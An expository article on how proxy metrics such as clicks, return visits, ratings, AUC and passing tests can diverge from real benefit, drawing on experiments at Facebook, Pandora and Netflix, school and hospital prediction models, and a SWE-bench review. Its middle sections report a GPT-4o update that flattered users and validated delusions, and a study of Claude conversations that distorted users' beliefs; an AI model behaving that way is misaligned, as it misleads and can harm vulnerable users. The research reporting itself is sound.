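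Sending fewer notifications immediately reduces visits, because some people return within minutes of receiving one. Facebook's data scientists suspected that users who were happier with the service would eventually use it more, so they kept a test of sending fewer notifications running for a year. Use among people who received fewer gradually recovered and then exceeded use in the comparison group. The data scientists concluded that people who were interrupted less opened the app more often of their own accord.

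Sending fewer notifications does not always reduce visits, even at first. Instagram had been choosing notifications by how likely people were to click on them, but some of those people would have opened the app anyway. Meta (2022) reports that Instagram switched to choosing them by how much each notification changed a person's behaviour. Instagram then sent far fewer notifications and saw no fall in engagement.

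Facebook tested the signals that push down low-quality posts by giving a holdout group a feed with fewer of these signals. A holdout group is a random set of users whom a company leaves out of a change so that it can keep measuring the effect. The signals against clickbait and against pages built to carry ads mattered most. Without them, people saw and clicked on more for a month, but two years later they were less active than everyone else.

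The two-year result is weaker evidence than it looks. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies often keep updating the product during a long experiment. If Facebook improved its quality signals during those two years, some of the later difference between users who had them and the holdout group would reflect that improvement. The one-month and two-year results also come from different documents, and the two-year result is a general statement about activity, without a figure. The YouTube numbers come from an executive's account in a 2017 book. All three cases are believable and fit the Bing experiment, but readers can't check them as they could a published trial.

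In an earlier, related case, YouTube stopped choosing videos by predicted clicks alone in 2012 and began to count how long people would watch. Clicks fell in the short term and retention rose in the long term. YouTube had decided to care less about clicks, so it had a reason to wait despite the early drop.

### Effects that changed only in size

Pinterest tested badges, the small numbers that appear on an app's icon when there is something new to see. They raised daily active users by 7% at first, but the gain settled at 2.5% in a test that lasted more than a year. A former Pinterest engineer, quoted in *アプリアイコンにお知らせの数字バッジはつけよう* (2024), reports that badges also turned some would-be marginal or dormant users into regular ones. Launching the badges was the right decision at either figure, but a team that forecast next year's audience by adding up its early gains would have counted this one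 at nearly three times its lasting value.

Effects can also grow over time. When YouTube tested more varied recommendations on its home page for over four months, the increase in people who watched something every day grew as the test went on, according to Sigerson and colleagues.

The most thorough long experiment is *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which varied the number of ads for almost 35 million listeners of Pandora, an internet radio service, between June 2014 and April 2016. Each listener stayed for all 21 months in one of nine groups, which combined three, four or six interruptions an hour with an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads in each. The schedules ranged from three to twelve ads an hour, but Pandora did not always have a suitable ad to play, so the top group heard only a little more than twice as many as the bottom one.

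More ads led people to listen for fewer hours and on fewer days, and made them less likely to still be listening in the final month. The effect was three times as large as a one-month experiment would have found. Goli and colleagues suggest that listeners are slow to notice a change in the number of ads, and that listening is a habit, so listening less now makes the service less attractive later.

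Although the direction of the effect never changed, a difference of this size can reverse a business decision. Suppose a radio service plays 10% more ads an hour, and after one month people listen 4% less. Ad revenue is then 5.6% higher than before the change, because 1.10 × 0.96 = 1.056. If the drop in listening eventually triples to 12%, revenue is 3.2% lower than before the change, because 1.10 × 0.88 = 0.968.

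Showing more ads also led more Pandora listeners to pay for the ad-free version. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* reports a later experiment with more than seven million users, in which the effect on subscriptions settled in less than six months, while the effect on listening took more than a year. A manager who checked the results at six months would have seen the full gain in subscriptions but only part of the loss in listening.

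Google had a similar experience with search ads. Users who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. *Focus on the Long-Term*, by Hohnhold and colleagues, calls this ads blindness and traces it to the quality of the ads that people had previously seen or clicked on. The effect was strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads in mobile search by about 50% over two years. A short test might well have favoured more ads, but Hohnhold and colleagues report that the cut was good for both users and the business.

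### How common reversals are

Despite these cases, ranking by engagement can also help retain users. Social media companies have repeatedly compared it with a feed that shows mostly the newest posts first, and *Ranking by Engagement* (Cunningham, 2023) reports that users of the engagement-ranked feed consistently stay more active in the long run. In a 2020 experiment, time spent over three months was about 20% lower on Facebook and 10% lower on Instagram with a mostly chronological feed. Twitter kept some users on a chronological feed from 2016, and years later they were seeing about 38% fewer posts a day. These results suggest that, for a change this large, short-term engagement and long-term retention usually move in the same direction. However, the engagement-ranked feeds also used quality signals, so the comparisons do not show how a feed ranked by engagement alone would perform.

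Sigerson and colleagues go further. Their paper came out of a day-long workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities, who spent eight hours revising a set of claims that the organisers had drafted beforehand. Most participants did not regard sign reversals as a common problem. They thought that the published literature exaggerates them, because a reversal makes a more interesting paper than a test in which nothing surprising happened. They expected reversals mainly in three areas:

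- changes to the quality or relevance of content;
- games that charge players so aggressively that they leave;
- tests of prices, where customers book at different times in advance.

This testimony deserves weight because the participants had seen many unpublished experiments. A platform with more than ten million monthly users typically runs between 10,000 and 100,000 or more experiments a year, so a handful of famous reversals is very weak evidence of how often reversals happen. But even a low rate could matter. If 1% of 10,000 tests reversed, a company would make up to 100 wrong decisions a year, concentrated in changes to quality and price, which tend to be important.

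Kohavi and colleagues found similar evidence at Microsoft, where they could not find any experiment in which novelty, or users' slowness to adapt, turned a statistically significant result into a significant one in the opposite direction. They also warn that many apparent trends are noise. In a three-week test of a change with no effect, the first day's result has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% range for the final result. As more data come in, the average drifts back towards zero, which an engineer hoping for success may mistake for users getting used to the new feature.

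*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compares decisions based on the first two weeks of data with decisions based on two months, using tests of 1,098 variants of Netflix's personalisation algorithms. The early decisions used a surrogate index, which here predicted a metric's two-month average from its daily values in the first 14 days. The early and later decisions agreed about 95% of the time.

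That figure is misleading because most variants do not deserve a launch on either date, just as accuracy is misleading when cancellations are rare. The early decision found 65% of the variants that Netflix would have launched after two months, and the later data supported 79% of its choices. These percentages are consistent with 95% agreement only if about one variant in ten was worth launching. A rule of never launching anything would then have agreed with the two-month decision about 90% of the time. Roughly 105 variants passed after two months, and the early decision would have launched about 68 of them, missed 37 and launched 18 that did not pass.

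None of those 18 was significantly harmful at two months, which is more reassuring. Many of the disagreements may also be due to chance, since the two-month results are noisy. So Netflix has good evidence that, for ordinary changes to a recommender, a clear gain at two weeks seldom becomes a clear loss by two months.

The comparison is biased towards agreement because the two-month average includes the first two weeks. If a variant raises the metric by 1% for 14 days and lowers it by 0.2% for the next 49, its average effect over the 63 days is still slightly positive, although users have been worse off for seven weeks.

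Two months is also short compared with the year that Facebook's notification test needed. Zhang and colleagues compared early and late values of the same metric, which is different from testing whether clicks predict retention. Bing's bug was misleading mainly because the company could have judged it by queries instead of sessions.

### Reversals that nobody sees

Companies decide which experiments to continue partly based on early results, and this hides later reversals. If a change looks bad after two weeks, the team usually stops the test, so nobody learns whether it would have become beneficial. If it looks good, the team releases it to everyone. Without a comparison group, the team can't tell whether a later decline came from the change, a competitor, the season or another launch.

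Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that long experiments are an unusual sample with few harmful changes, because teams tend to end ordinary tests that show very large effects in either direction and stop the obviously bad changes first. The workshop's participants mostly learned from the same incomplete records and agreed that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects develop.

A permanent holdout group can help detect launches whose early gains don't last. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* describes how Facebook withholds all its tested changes from some users to measure the combined effect of those changes over a longer period. If the combined effect is much smaller than the sum of the early gains, the company knows that some gains faded or reversed, but not which ones.

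A holdout cannot recover the benefits of changes that a team abandoned too soon. Kohavi and colleagues see little value in extending a test that is significantly negative after a couple of weeks, and prefer to move on to the next idea. This is sensible for most changes, because most fail and waiting takes time away from other ideas. But applying the rule could have ended Facebook's notification test and YouTube's test on low-quality videos before the benefits appeared. A team with good reason to expect a delayed benefit should decide before the test starts how long it will wait.

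## When users come back but are not better off

Retention is itself a proxy for benefit to the user. Even a company that runs an experiment for a year will learn only whether users stayed, not whether staying did them any good. This gap matters a great deal for chatbots because people ask them about their health, work and relationships, where an answer can please someone without helping them.

### Why return visits might measure benefit

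In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says that it does not judge ChatGPT by clicks or time spent, and that less time in the product often means the product worked. But the company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it believes people come back to what is useful.

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, went further in a podcast interview, BG2Pod's *ChatGPT* (2026). Asked to divide 100 points among his metrics, he said he would put them all on long-term retention, reasoning that people who are still coming back after three months must be getting their problems solved. He also said that no single metric was enough to optimise for. His interviewer had outside data showing that, unusually, some users who drift away return months later. Turley said this happens because people need months to discover which parts of their lives they can hand over to a chatbot.

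This argument has some merit. Every visit takes time and rival chatbots are easy to reach, so someone who keeps getting bad tax advice will probably go elsewhere, as Bing's users seem to have done with their harder questions. But the argument assumes that users can tell good help from bad. A programmer learns within minutes whether the code runs, while someone who asks whether to leave a partner may never learn whether the advice was good, and will judge it partly by how it felt. People also return to things that flatter them or that they can't give up. And good teaching could lower the return rate, because a student who has learned to solve equations has less reason to ask for solutions.

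### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In spring 2025, ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI updated every few months. One update went wrong in a way that tested the argument for using return visits as a metric. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and a New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), give complementary accounts of it. The Times reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

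OpenAI finishes training its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so this signal is often useful. But users tend to approve of responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

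The engineers made many versions of the update, kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and A/B tested these on a small share of users. Users preferred the responses of one version, which staff called HH, and, according to four employees, were more likely to come back to it daily. By then the product team was paying close attention to return rates.

HH also had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and it validated users in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy, its tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The post-mortem gives a milder account, in which some testers felt that the model was slightly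 off but hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI chose the good numbers over the testers' impressions and launched HH.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users immediately complained about ChatGPT's absurd praise. When one user jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. The model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, and this worried OpenAI more than the praise did. By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed ChatGPT's standing instructions that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours.

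| Step | Measure | Result for HH | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down | Agreeable responses earned more reward | Users also approve of flattery |
| Offline evaluation | Scores on maths, coding, chat, personality and safety | Generally good | No launch test covered sycophancy |
| A/B test | Ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users liked it and returned more often | Users' approval was also a training signal |
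| Hands-on testing | Staff impressions | Felt off | Managers gave the numbers more weight |

The gap in the offline tests was avoidable. Fortune noted that OpenAI's published rules for its models already prohibited flattering users, and that its rival Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI was working on such tests but had not yet added them to its launch process.

The A/B test was supposed to check the result of training, but the test and the training both relied heavily on what users liked in the moment. If training teaches a model to flatter people because they reward flattery, then a test that measures whether people like the model will count the flattery as an improvement. The staff who tried HH were a more independent check, because they compared its behaviour with how OpenAI wanted it to behave.

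Some respected people in AI suspected that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, calls the flattery a simple training and evaluation error. People who shape chatbots' behaviour at the leading companies had told him that they did not consider retention at all. This is compatible with the Times account, because retention can influence the result even if the people who train a model don't aim at it, provided that managers choose among the finished versions partly by how often users return.

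HH lasted only about three and a half days, so nobody knows whether its users would still have been returning after three months. Perhaps they would have tired of the praise, and Turley's preferred metric would have revealed the problem. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

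Experience with the version that replaced HH gives a reason to doubt that waiting would have been enough. OpenAI went back to GG, its March version, to keep its gains in maths, science and coding, although chief executive Sam Altman said that the last couple of updates had both been too sycophantic. Through the spring and summer, some people returned to ChatGPT for hours every day while it encouraged their delusions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalised and three died. These cases show that people can keep returning to a product while coming to serious harm, but not how often the chatbot caused a crisis, since some of these people might have had one anyway.

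Harm of this kind is also too rare to affect an average much. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In an A/B test with 100,000 users in each group, that would be 70 people. Suppose a more flattering version raised the number to 105, and the 35 extra people all started coming back every day. The daily return rate would rise by 0.035 percentage points, so the harm would appear as a slight improvement. At the time, OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it had no other metric that might have revealed the problem.

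### What OpenAI changed, and what it still counted

In the post-mortem, OpenAI committed to treating problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality, as reasons to block a launch, based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and run early trials of some updates with volunteers. Under this policy, the testers' doubts could have stopped HH. But OpenAI did not specify how many testers must object, or how strongly, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company is following the policy.

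In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford who compared it with GPT-4o found it better at detecting mental health problems. But some users said it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend.

In October, Turley told all employees that OpenAI was in a "Code Orange", which Quartz explains is the middle of three levels the company uses to mark how urgently a product needs improving. According to four employees, he wrote that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. A company can pursue such a goal harmlessly, for example by making its product faster and more reliable. Both were aims of the "code red" that followed in December, as was more personalisation. But a safety improvement that makes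 people visit less often would move the company further from its target for daily users, so the target puts pressure on the promise to block bad launches.

OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, Palazzolo and Woo (2026) report in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*. The company's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use the chatbot more often and for more kinds of task over time. Six months after signing up, users send about 50% more messages a day and use it for almost twice as many kinds of work, according to TechWeb's *OpenAI：模型已覆盖全球超10亿活跃用户* (2026). The wider range of tasks is better evidence of usefulness, because someone who is merely hooked could send more messages about the same thing. Neither figure measures whether the tasks went well. If the averages cover only people who are still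 active, they would rise as light users leave, even if nobody changed their habits.

OpenAI, which is introducing advertising, has also promised not to optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. A column in Advisor Perspectives (2026) argues that this pledge will be hard to keep and hard to measure, because even small increases in engagement can bring in a lot of advertising money. The pledge covers only time spent, so OpenAI could keep it and still optimise for the number of visits.

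### Heavy use and loneliness

Getting direct evidence on whether chatbot users are better off requires asking them about their lives. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a joint study by MIT and OpenAI in which researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. Participants answered questionnaires about loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

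Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and more compulsive in their use, and they socialised less. This held after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting score on the same measure. Use averaged only 5.3 minutes a day but ranged from one minute to almost 28.

The researchers did not randomly assign how much participants used the chatbot, so these results do not show that heavy use caused the loneliness. Someone who loses a friend in the second week may feel lonelier and also talk to the chatbot more, and adjusting for loneliness at the start would not remove that effect. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but every participant used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain the fall. Because the researchers told everyone to come back daily, the study can't show whether people who choose to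 return are better off.

The comparison of voice with text also suggests that more use isn't necessarily harmful. People with the expressive voice spent 6.2 minutes a day with ChatGPT, about 40% more than people with text. But at the same amount of use, they were slightly less lonely and less dependent than the text users, although this advantage shrank among heavier users. Comparing people at the same amount of use weakens the randomisation a little, because the voice itself affected how long people talked. A feature that increases use may therefore help some users and harm others.

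Because of the study, OpenAI's safety researchers suggested reminding people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed, and that the idea lapsed until months later, after reports of severe harm. The critics were right that the study did not establish the cause. But a reminder is easy to add, and OpenAI could have tested it by showing it to a random half of its heaviest users and surveying both halves a month later.

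### What people say they want

Researchers can also check whether engagement reflects benefit by asking people about each item a system shows them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets in each person's feed as Twitter ranked it by predicted engagement, and the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked, for each tweet, whether the person wanted to see tweets like it.

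People rated the engagement-ranked tweets only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the newest-first tweets. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a random tweet from the ranked feed would get a higher rating than a random one from the newest-first feed about 52% of the time. People rated the ranked feed's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower, so those would get the higher rating about 45% of the time. The ranked feed's political tweets were also much angrier, and its tweets overall made people feel worse about their political opponents.

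Ranking by engagement had almost no effect on how much people said they wanted the tweets, although Twitter's own comparison with a chronological feed found a large effect on how much they used the site. The audit looked at only the top of each feed at one point in time, and its participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. A visit may also be worth more to someone than the average of its tweets, for example if one tweet leads to a job.

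When people's behaviour differs from what they say they want, a platform could rank by what they say. Milli and colleagues tested this by selecting the ten tweets each person rated highest out of about 20. The resulting feed had less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's, but the drop in partisan content came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostile tweets about the reader's opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed. The feed people said they wanted was more pleasant, but it might leave them less well informed.

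Survey answers are therefore proxies too. In the published version of the audit, Milli and colleagues note that economists have traditionally trusted behaviour more, because what people say may not predict what they do and may be shaped by what they think the researcher wants to hear. Surveys also produce fewer answers than clicks, so platforms have to train models to predict what everyone else would have answered, and those predictions are another proxy. Even so, surveys have different faults from clicks, so a change that does well on both is a safer choice than one that does well on clicks alone. Eighteen experts from seven platforms agreed at a workshop that using surveys to rank content can also improve retention.

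### Approval of conversations that may do harm

A study of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, most clearly shows the limits of asking users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to search 1.5 million conversations for ones that could distort a person's beliefs about reality, or in which the person left moral judgements or important personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases of the most common kind, potential distortion of beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

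The researchers then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. OpenAI had trained GPT-4o on the same kind of feedback.

Ratings differed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was well below average in conversations with signs that users had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then regretted it because it did not sound like them. But approval was above average where users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Many of these users had acted on those beliefs, for instance by ending a relationship, and most still held them.

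OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight may help in only some of these cases. A survey a month later might well catch the regretted message, because by then the sender knows how it went. It would do little for someone who still believes in a conspiracy that the chatbot confirmed, because that person may be a very satisfied and regular user.

The evidence is limited because the ratings come only from people who chose to give them, the software sometimes misclassifies conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also studied single conversations, so they could not measure how ratings relate to retention. But in the conversations with severe signs of dependence, they describe people who kept coming back compulsively after saying they meant to act on their own, and a return-rate metric would count those visits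 as successes.

Companies rarely train on raw ratings alone. They also use preference models, which learn from human judgements to predict which of several responses people would prefer. The researchers tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They generated 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over a user's judgement, had Claude write 32 responses to each, and had the preference model pick the best. The responses it picked took over the user's judgement about as often as responses chosen at random. On these artificial prompts, unlike the raw ratings, the preference model did not favour such responses, but it did not select against them either, even when better ones were available.

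## When accurate predictions do not improve results

A chatbot gives its output directly to the person it is supposed to help. In schools and hospitals, a model's output is more often a warning that someone else has to act on, so even an accurate warning may not change the outcome.

For a prediction to change a result, someone has to learn something new from it and act on it, and the action has to work. Suppose a school's model flags 100 pupils, all of whom will drop out unless they get more help. Staff already knew that 80 of them were in trouble. They act on 10 of the other 20, and the help works for 2:

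100 pupils × 20% new to staff × 50% acted on × 20% helped = 2

If a better model found 110 such pupils and the other rates stayed the same, 2.2 would stay in school. The number might be slightly higher, because the extra ten are probably harder to spot, so staff are less likely to know about them already. With the original model, 4 would stay if staff acted on all 20 of the pupils they didn't already know about, or 5 if the help instead worked for half of those who got it. Offline evaluation measures only how many such pupils the model finds, and in this school the other three factors keep the result low.

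### The cost of false alarms

Real models also flag pupils who would have graduated anyway, and helping them takes time that others needed. Medical statisticians weigh these false positives against the true positives, the cases a model flags correctly, with a measure called net benefit:

net benefit = true positives ÷ people − (false positives ÷ people) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here p is the decision threshold, the lowest probability at which acting is worthwhile. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who would do at most 10 biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer, which means a threshold of 10%. Nine needless biopsies offset the benefit of finding one cancer, so each counts as one ninth, or 0.1 ÷ 0.9. In general the weight is p ÷ (1 − p), because p × benefit = (1 − p) × harm at the threshold.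 A model is worth using only if its net benefit is higher than that of acting on everybody and higher than zero, the net benefit of acting on nobody.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies net benefit to a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The model's AUC was 0.91 in 894 women due for surgery. At a threshold of 10%, it selected 414 of the 434 women with a malignant tumour and 164 of the 460 with a benign one for an advanced operation. Its net benefit was 414 ÷ 894 − (164 ÷ 894) ÷ 9, or 0.44. Giving every woman the advanced operation would have a net benefit of 0.43.

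Compared with operating on all 894 women, the model spares 296 of them an operation they don't need but sends 20 women with cancer for too limited an operation. Doctors would rather operate needlessly nine times than miss one cancer, so at that ratio sparing 296 women counts as much as finding 33 cancers. Subtracting the 20 leaves a net gain equivalent to finding 13 more cancers. The gain is small because almost half of the women had cancer and doctors give missed cases so much weight, which already made operating on everyone a reasonable policy. The AUC measures none of this, and Van Calster and colleagues conclude that no AUC is high enough to label a model useful.

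Two models with the same AUC can also suit different decisions. For example, two models could each have an AUC of 0.75 for a group of 1,000 pupils, of whom 100 will drop out. Model A flags 90 of the future dropouts and 360 other pupils, while Model B flags 60 of the future dropouts and 90 other pupils.

| Decision threshold | Net benefit of A, per 1,000 pupils | Net benefit of B, per 1,000 pupils | Net benefit of helping everyone, per 1,000 pupils |
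|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71 | 55 | 53 |
| 10% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 38 | −125 |

A school might think a phone call home is worthwhile for a student with a 5% risk of dropping out, in which case it should choose A. For a year of tutoring, the threshold might be 20%. B is then clearly better, and using A is no better than tutoring nobody.

Two models can also rank people equally well but give them different probabilities. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing all of a prostate cancer model's predictions by ten. The patients stay in the same order, so the AUC doesn't change, but a man with a 40% risk is told it is 4% and decides against a biopsy. No predicted risk can exceed 10%, so a doctor with a 10% threshold would hardly ever do a biopsy. The example is artificial, but milder errors of this kind occur in practice. The ovarian model underestimated risk in the 894 women, who had 23%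 more malignant tumours than it predicted. One real prostate model's estimates were so low that using it had a lower net benefit than taking a biopsy from every man at elevated risk.

Net benefit is still a proxy. In the example of the 100 pupils, it would count 100 true positives, though the help changed the result for only two. The effect of the help enters the calculation only through the threshold. Suppose a drug carries a 1% risk of a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If it prevents a tenth of heart attacks, it is worth taking when a patient's risk of a heart attack is at least 10%. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. A school that doesn't know whether its tutoring works can't set a threshold this way or tell whether its flags are worth acting on.

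### Warnings about school dropouts

Wisconsin had this problem on a large scale. From 2012 to 2023, the state's education department ran a Dropout Early Warning System, which used more than 40 facts about each middle-school pupil to estimate their chance of graduating from high school on time. It labelled about 11% of pupils high-risk and 6% moderate-risk. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) compared the predictions for about 215,000 pupils with their later outcomes. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. The system's AUC was 0.80.

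The predictions were therefore good at ranking pupils by risk. To find out whether they also helped pupils, Perdomo and colleagues used a regression discontinuity design, comparing pupils whose scores fell just on either side of the cutoff for the high-risk label. These pupils are nearly alike, so a jump in graduation rates at the cutoff would be due to the label and whatever schools did because of it. Among 1,888 pupils close to the cutoff, the label raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −2 to 11.6 points.

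This does not show that the system failed. Five points is about the difference between a school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th, so if the estimate is right, the label was very valuable. The estimate also compares two labels, rather than having the system with going without it. If staff helped moderate-risk pupils too, the whole system did more than the estimate suggests. But after almost a decade, the state could not rule out that its accurate warnings had no effect.

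The department also could not find out which step had failed. It advised schools to deal with high-risk pupils first and offered training, and about two thirds of districts looked at the scores each year. However, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), it gave schools no prescriptive guidance on how to act on a score, and nobody systematically recorded what help the pupils got. If the label did nothing, counsellors may have already known these pupils, had no time for them, distrusted the score, or offered help that didn't work. These causes need different remedies, and a more accurate model would not address any of them.

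Randomised trials of similar systems elsewhere suggest problems with the steps that follow prediction. In one trial, about half of 73 schools in three Midwestern states adopted an early warning system. After a year, these schools had slightly less chronic absence than the others, but no fewer suspensions or pupils with low grades. They also struggled to implement the system. The trial was too short to measure an effect on graduation.

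Perdomo and colleagues also question whether schools needed individual predictions. They trained one model on everything known about each pupil and another only on facts about the pupil's school and district, such as size and local incomes. The on-time graduation rate was 61% among the 11% of pupils the full model rated most at risk, and 68% among the 11% the school-level model rated most at risk. If help raises the chance of graduating by five percentage points for any pupil in either group, giving it to either group raises the statewide rate by 0.55 points. With about 65,000 pupils in each year, that is roughly 360 more graduates.

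The argument depends on the help raising every pupil's chance of graduating on time by the same number of percentage points. If it instead prevented a fixed share of dropouts, choosing pupils with the full model would prevent about a fifth more, because 39% of the pupils it selects fail to graduate on time, compared with 32% of those the school-level model selects. The school-level model also overlooks struggling pupils in good schools. But the gain from better prediction is modest compared with the gain from finding help that works, which Perdomo and colleagues consider the real bottleneck. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produce a tenth of its dropouts, and these schools can be identified without machine learning.

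### Predicting cost instead of need

The Wisconsin model did predict the event that schools wanted to prevent. When a model accurately predicts something else, even prompt and effective action goes to the wrong people. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the best-known case, a commercial program that affected millions of people and that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the program automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment. For patients from the 55th to the 96th percentile, it prompted their doctors for an opinion.

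The "risk" was the patient's predicted medical costs. Cost is an attractive label because insurers record every dollar and sick people tend to cost more. But because access to care was unequal, health systems spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that the researchers compared scores with health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients with the same score.

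A test of accuracy would have missed the racial disparity, because Black and White patients with the same score later had similar costs. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of patients getting extra help who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%. When they retrained the program to predict a combination of health and cost, the bias fell by 84%, HealthExec reports.

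This is strong evidence that the label was at fault, and encouraging evidence that a team can repair it. But the study compared only who would be offered the extra care, not how they fared with it, so it doesn't show whether patients' health would improve. The sickest patients may also not be the ones such a programme helps most. A hospital that wants to prevent the most illness would have to choose patients by how much the extra care would help each of them, much as Instagram came to choose its notifications.

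### Correct answers that do not reach the user

Medical chatbots give their predictions directly to the person who will act on them, which seems to avoid these problems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which advises the public on how urgently to seek care, on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* points out that no clinician is there to catch such a system's mistakes before they reach the patient. Advice that is too relaxed can delay life-saving treatment, while advice that is too cautious mostly leads to unnecessary appointments. A model that does well in medical licensing exams may still get the balance between these errors wrong.

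Even when a model is correct, its users have to understand its answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*. They gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbot models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or any source they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

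Given the full descriptions, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the people without a chatbot.

Users did not benefit from most of the models' knowledge because they left out important symptoms and did not reliably pick the right answer from the several possibilities the chatbots offered. Someone with a bad headache may not realise that a stiff neck is worth mentioning, but a doctor would know to ask about it.

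The participants were not ill, and a person in real pain might describe it more fully or might panic. The models date from 2024, and newer ones that ask more questions could well close part of the gap. But only a test with real users would show whether they have, because the 2024 models already had excellent results on the exam-style test despite the gap.

People may also go untreated even when a chatbot names the right condition. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that evidence on whether people follow a chatbot's advice comes largely from their stated intentions rather than their actions.

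### Code that passes its tests but does not ship

Software should be well suited to proxy metrics, since a computer can check within minutes whether code works. The widely used benchmark SWE-bench Verified runs automated tests on AI models' solutions to 500 real problems from open-source projects. But a project accepts a change only when a maintainer, someone responsible for its code, agrees to merge it.

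For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, which evaluates what AI systems can do, had four maintainers from three of these projects review 296 AI-written solutions and 47 human-written ones that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each solution. They accepted only 68% of the human-written ones, so their judgement varies, and METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68 to allow for this. A model with a raw rate of 34% therefore has an adjusted rate of 50%.

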